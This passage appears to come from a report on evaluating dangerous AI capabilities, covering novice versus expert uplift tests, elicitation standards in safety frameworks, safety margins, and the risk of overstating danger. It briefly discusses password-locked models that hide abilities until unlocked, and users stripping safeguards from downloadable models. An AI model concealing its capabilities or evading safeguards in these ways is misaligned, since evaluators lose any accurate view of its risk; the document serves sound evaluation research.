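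To test what a novice can do with a model, an evaluator can supply whatever a novice could realistically find and use. RAND's simple prompts to Claude Code met that condition fairly well because they contained no real security knowledge. If a specialist had corrected the agent's plan, the result would have shown what a specialist can do with a model. An evaluator can also give too little help. Once someone publishes a scaffold with a good plan built in, tests should include it, because any novice can download it.

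Scores on component tasks are much more informative when an expert directs the model, because the model doesn't have to join the steps. But a high score for the expert and model together isn't evidence of uplift by itself, since the expert might have succeeded anyway. Evaluators also need to know how experts do without the model.

Real tests often mix these cases. In OpenAI's browser test, GPT-6 Astra devised the attacks, but the experts pointed out that its first target lacked some of the usual protections. Such results are much easier to interpret if evaluators record all the help they gave and when they gave it.

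*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a system tested with restricted access may pose different risks when it has stronger tools or different users. Evaluators should therefore not rely only on tests of a model working alone to judge the risk when experts use it, or vice versa.

### Elicitation rules and safety margins

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these documents partly on whether developers had shown that their elicitation matched the efforts of likely attackers. One developer received 50% on this criterion. Its framework lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but gives no evidence that these efforts are thorough enough and doesn't connect them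 to any particular attacker.

Another weakness of that framework is that the developer uses these methods only if preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous ability. A model that does badly on the preliminary tests because of poor prompting might never receive the thorough ones. This order is safe only if the preliminary tests are generous, for example by allowing many attempts or treating a high component score as a reason to investigate further.

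Google DeepMind's researchers proposed a better standard, that a score should reflect what a motivated attacker could achieve with comparable effort. This standard is hard to apply unless evaluators state the attacker's budget, skills and access to the model. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 were more practical and asked Anthropic to raise its token limit or justify it.

Even a thorough search may miss the best method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour found in testing is usually only a lower bound on what a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin, acting before the measured score reaches the level they consider dangerous.

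The rise in hacking time horizons with larger token budgets suggests how large a margin might have to be. A developer that considered 14-hour tasks dangerous but tested only with the smaller budget would have needed to act when it measured a time horizon of 2 hours. The right margin will differ between models and tasks, and will probably change as elicitation improves.

A margin that multiplies the measured score, for example by seven, fails when the score is zero, because the result is still zero. Gemma's jump from 0% to 48% is an extreme example. Evaluators who see no successes would learn more by scoring partial progress, supplying some of the steps, or trying a short training run than by applying a multiplier.

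OpenAI and Anthropic apply stronger safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. These precautions protect against some underestimates, but they don't measure how much better a model might do with further elicitation.

### Can evaluators try too hard?

Heavy elicitation can overstate realistic risk. An evaluator may have expert demonstrations, a large budget and a version of the model without safeguards, while most attackers have none of these. If developers treated every ability they found this way as an immediate danger, they might withhold useful models for little benefit. *FUSE* (2026) supports part of this objection by noting that a model can know hazardous facts and still refuse to reveal them, so a test of knowledge alone overstates the risk.

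But *FUSE* also warns against relying on refusals, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the few it answers. And some of the most effective elicitation doesn't seem to require a government's resources. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 on average, and a single good demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model.

The objection is strongest for a closed model whose developer controls training, monitors use and can tighten safeguards later. Evaluators should test such a model with its safeguards, as attackers would encounter it, and separately without them, to find out what the safeguards have to contain. For a model that anyone can download, the two results are much closer because users can remove the safeguards. They can also train the model on whole tasks and share the improved version, and the developer can't withdraw the copies.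 Strong elicitation before release therefore gives a much better estimate of the risk than it does for a closed model, though the estimate may still be too low.
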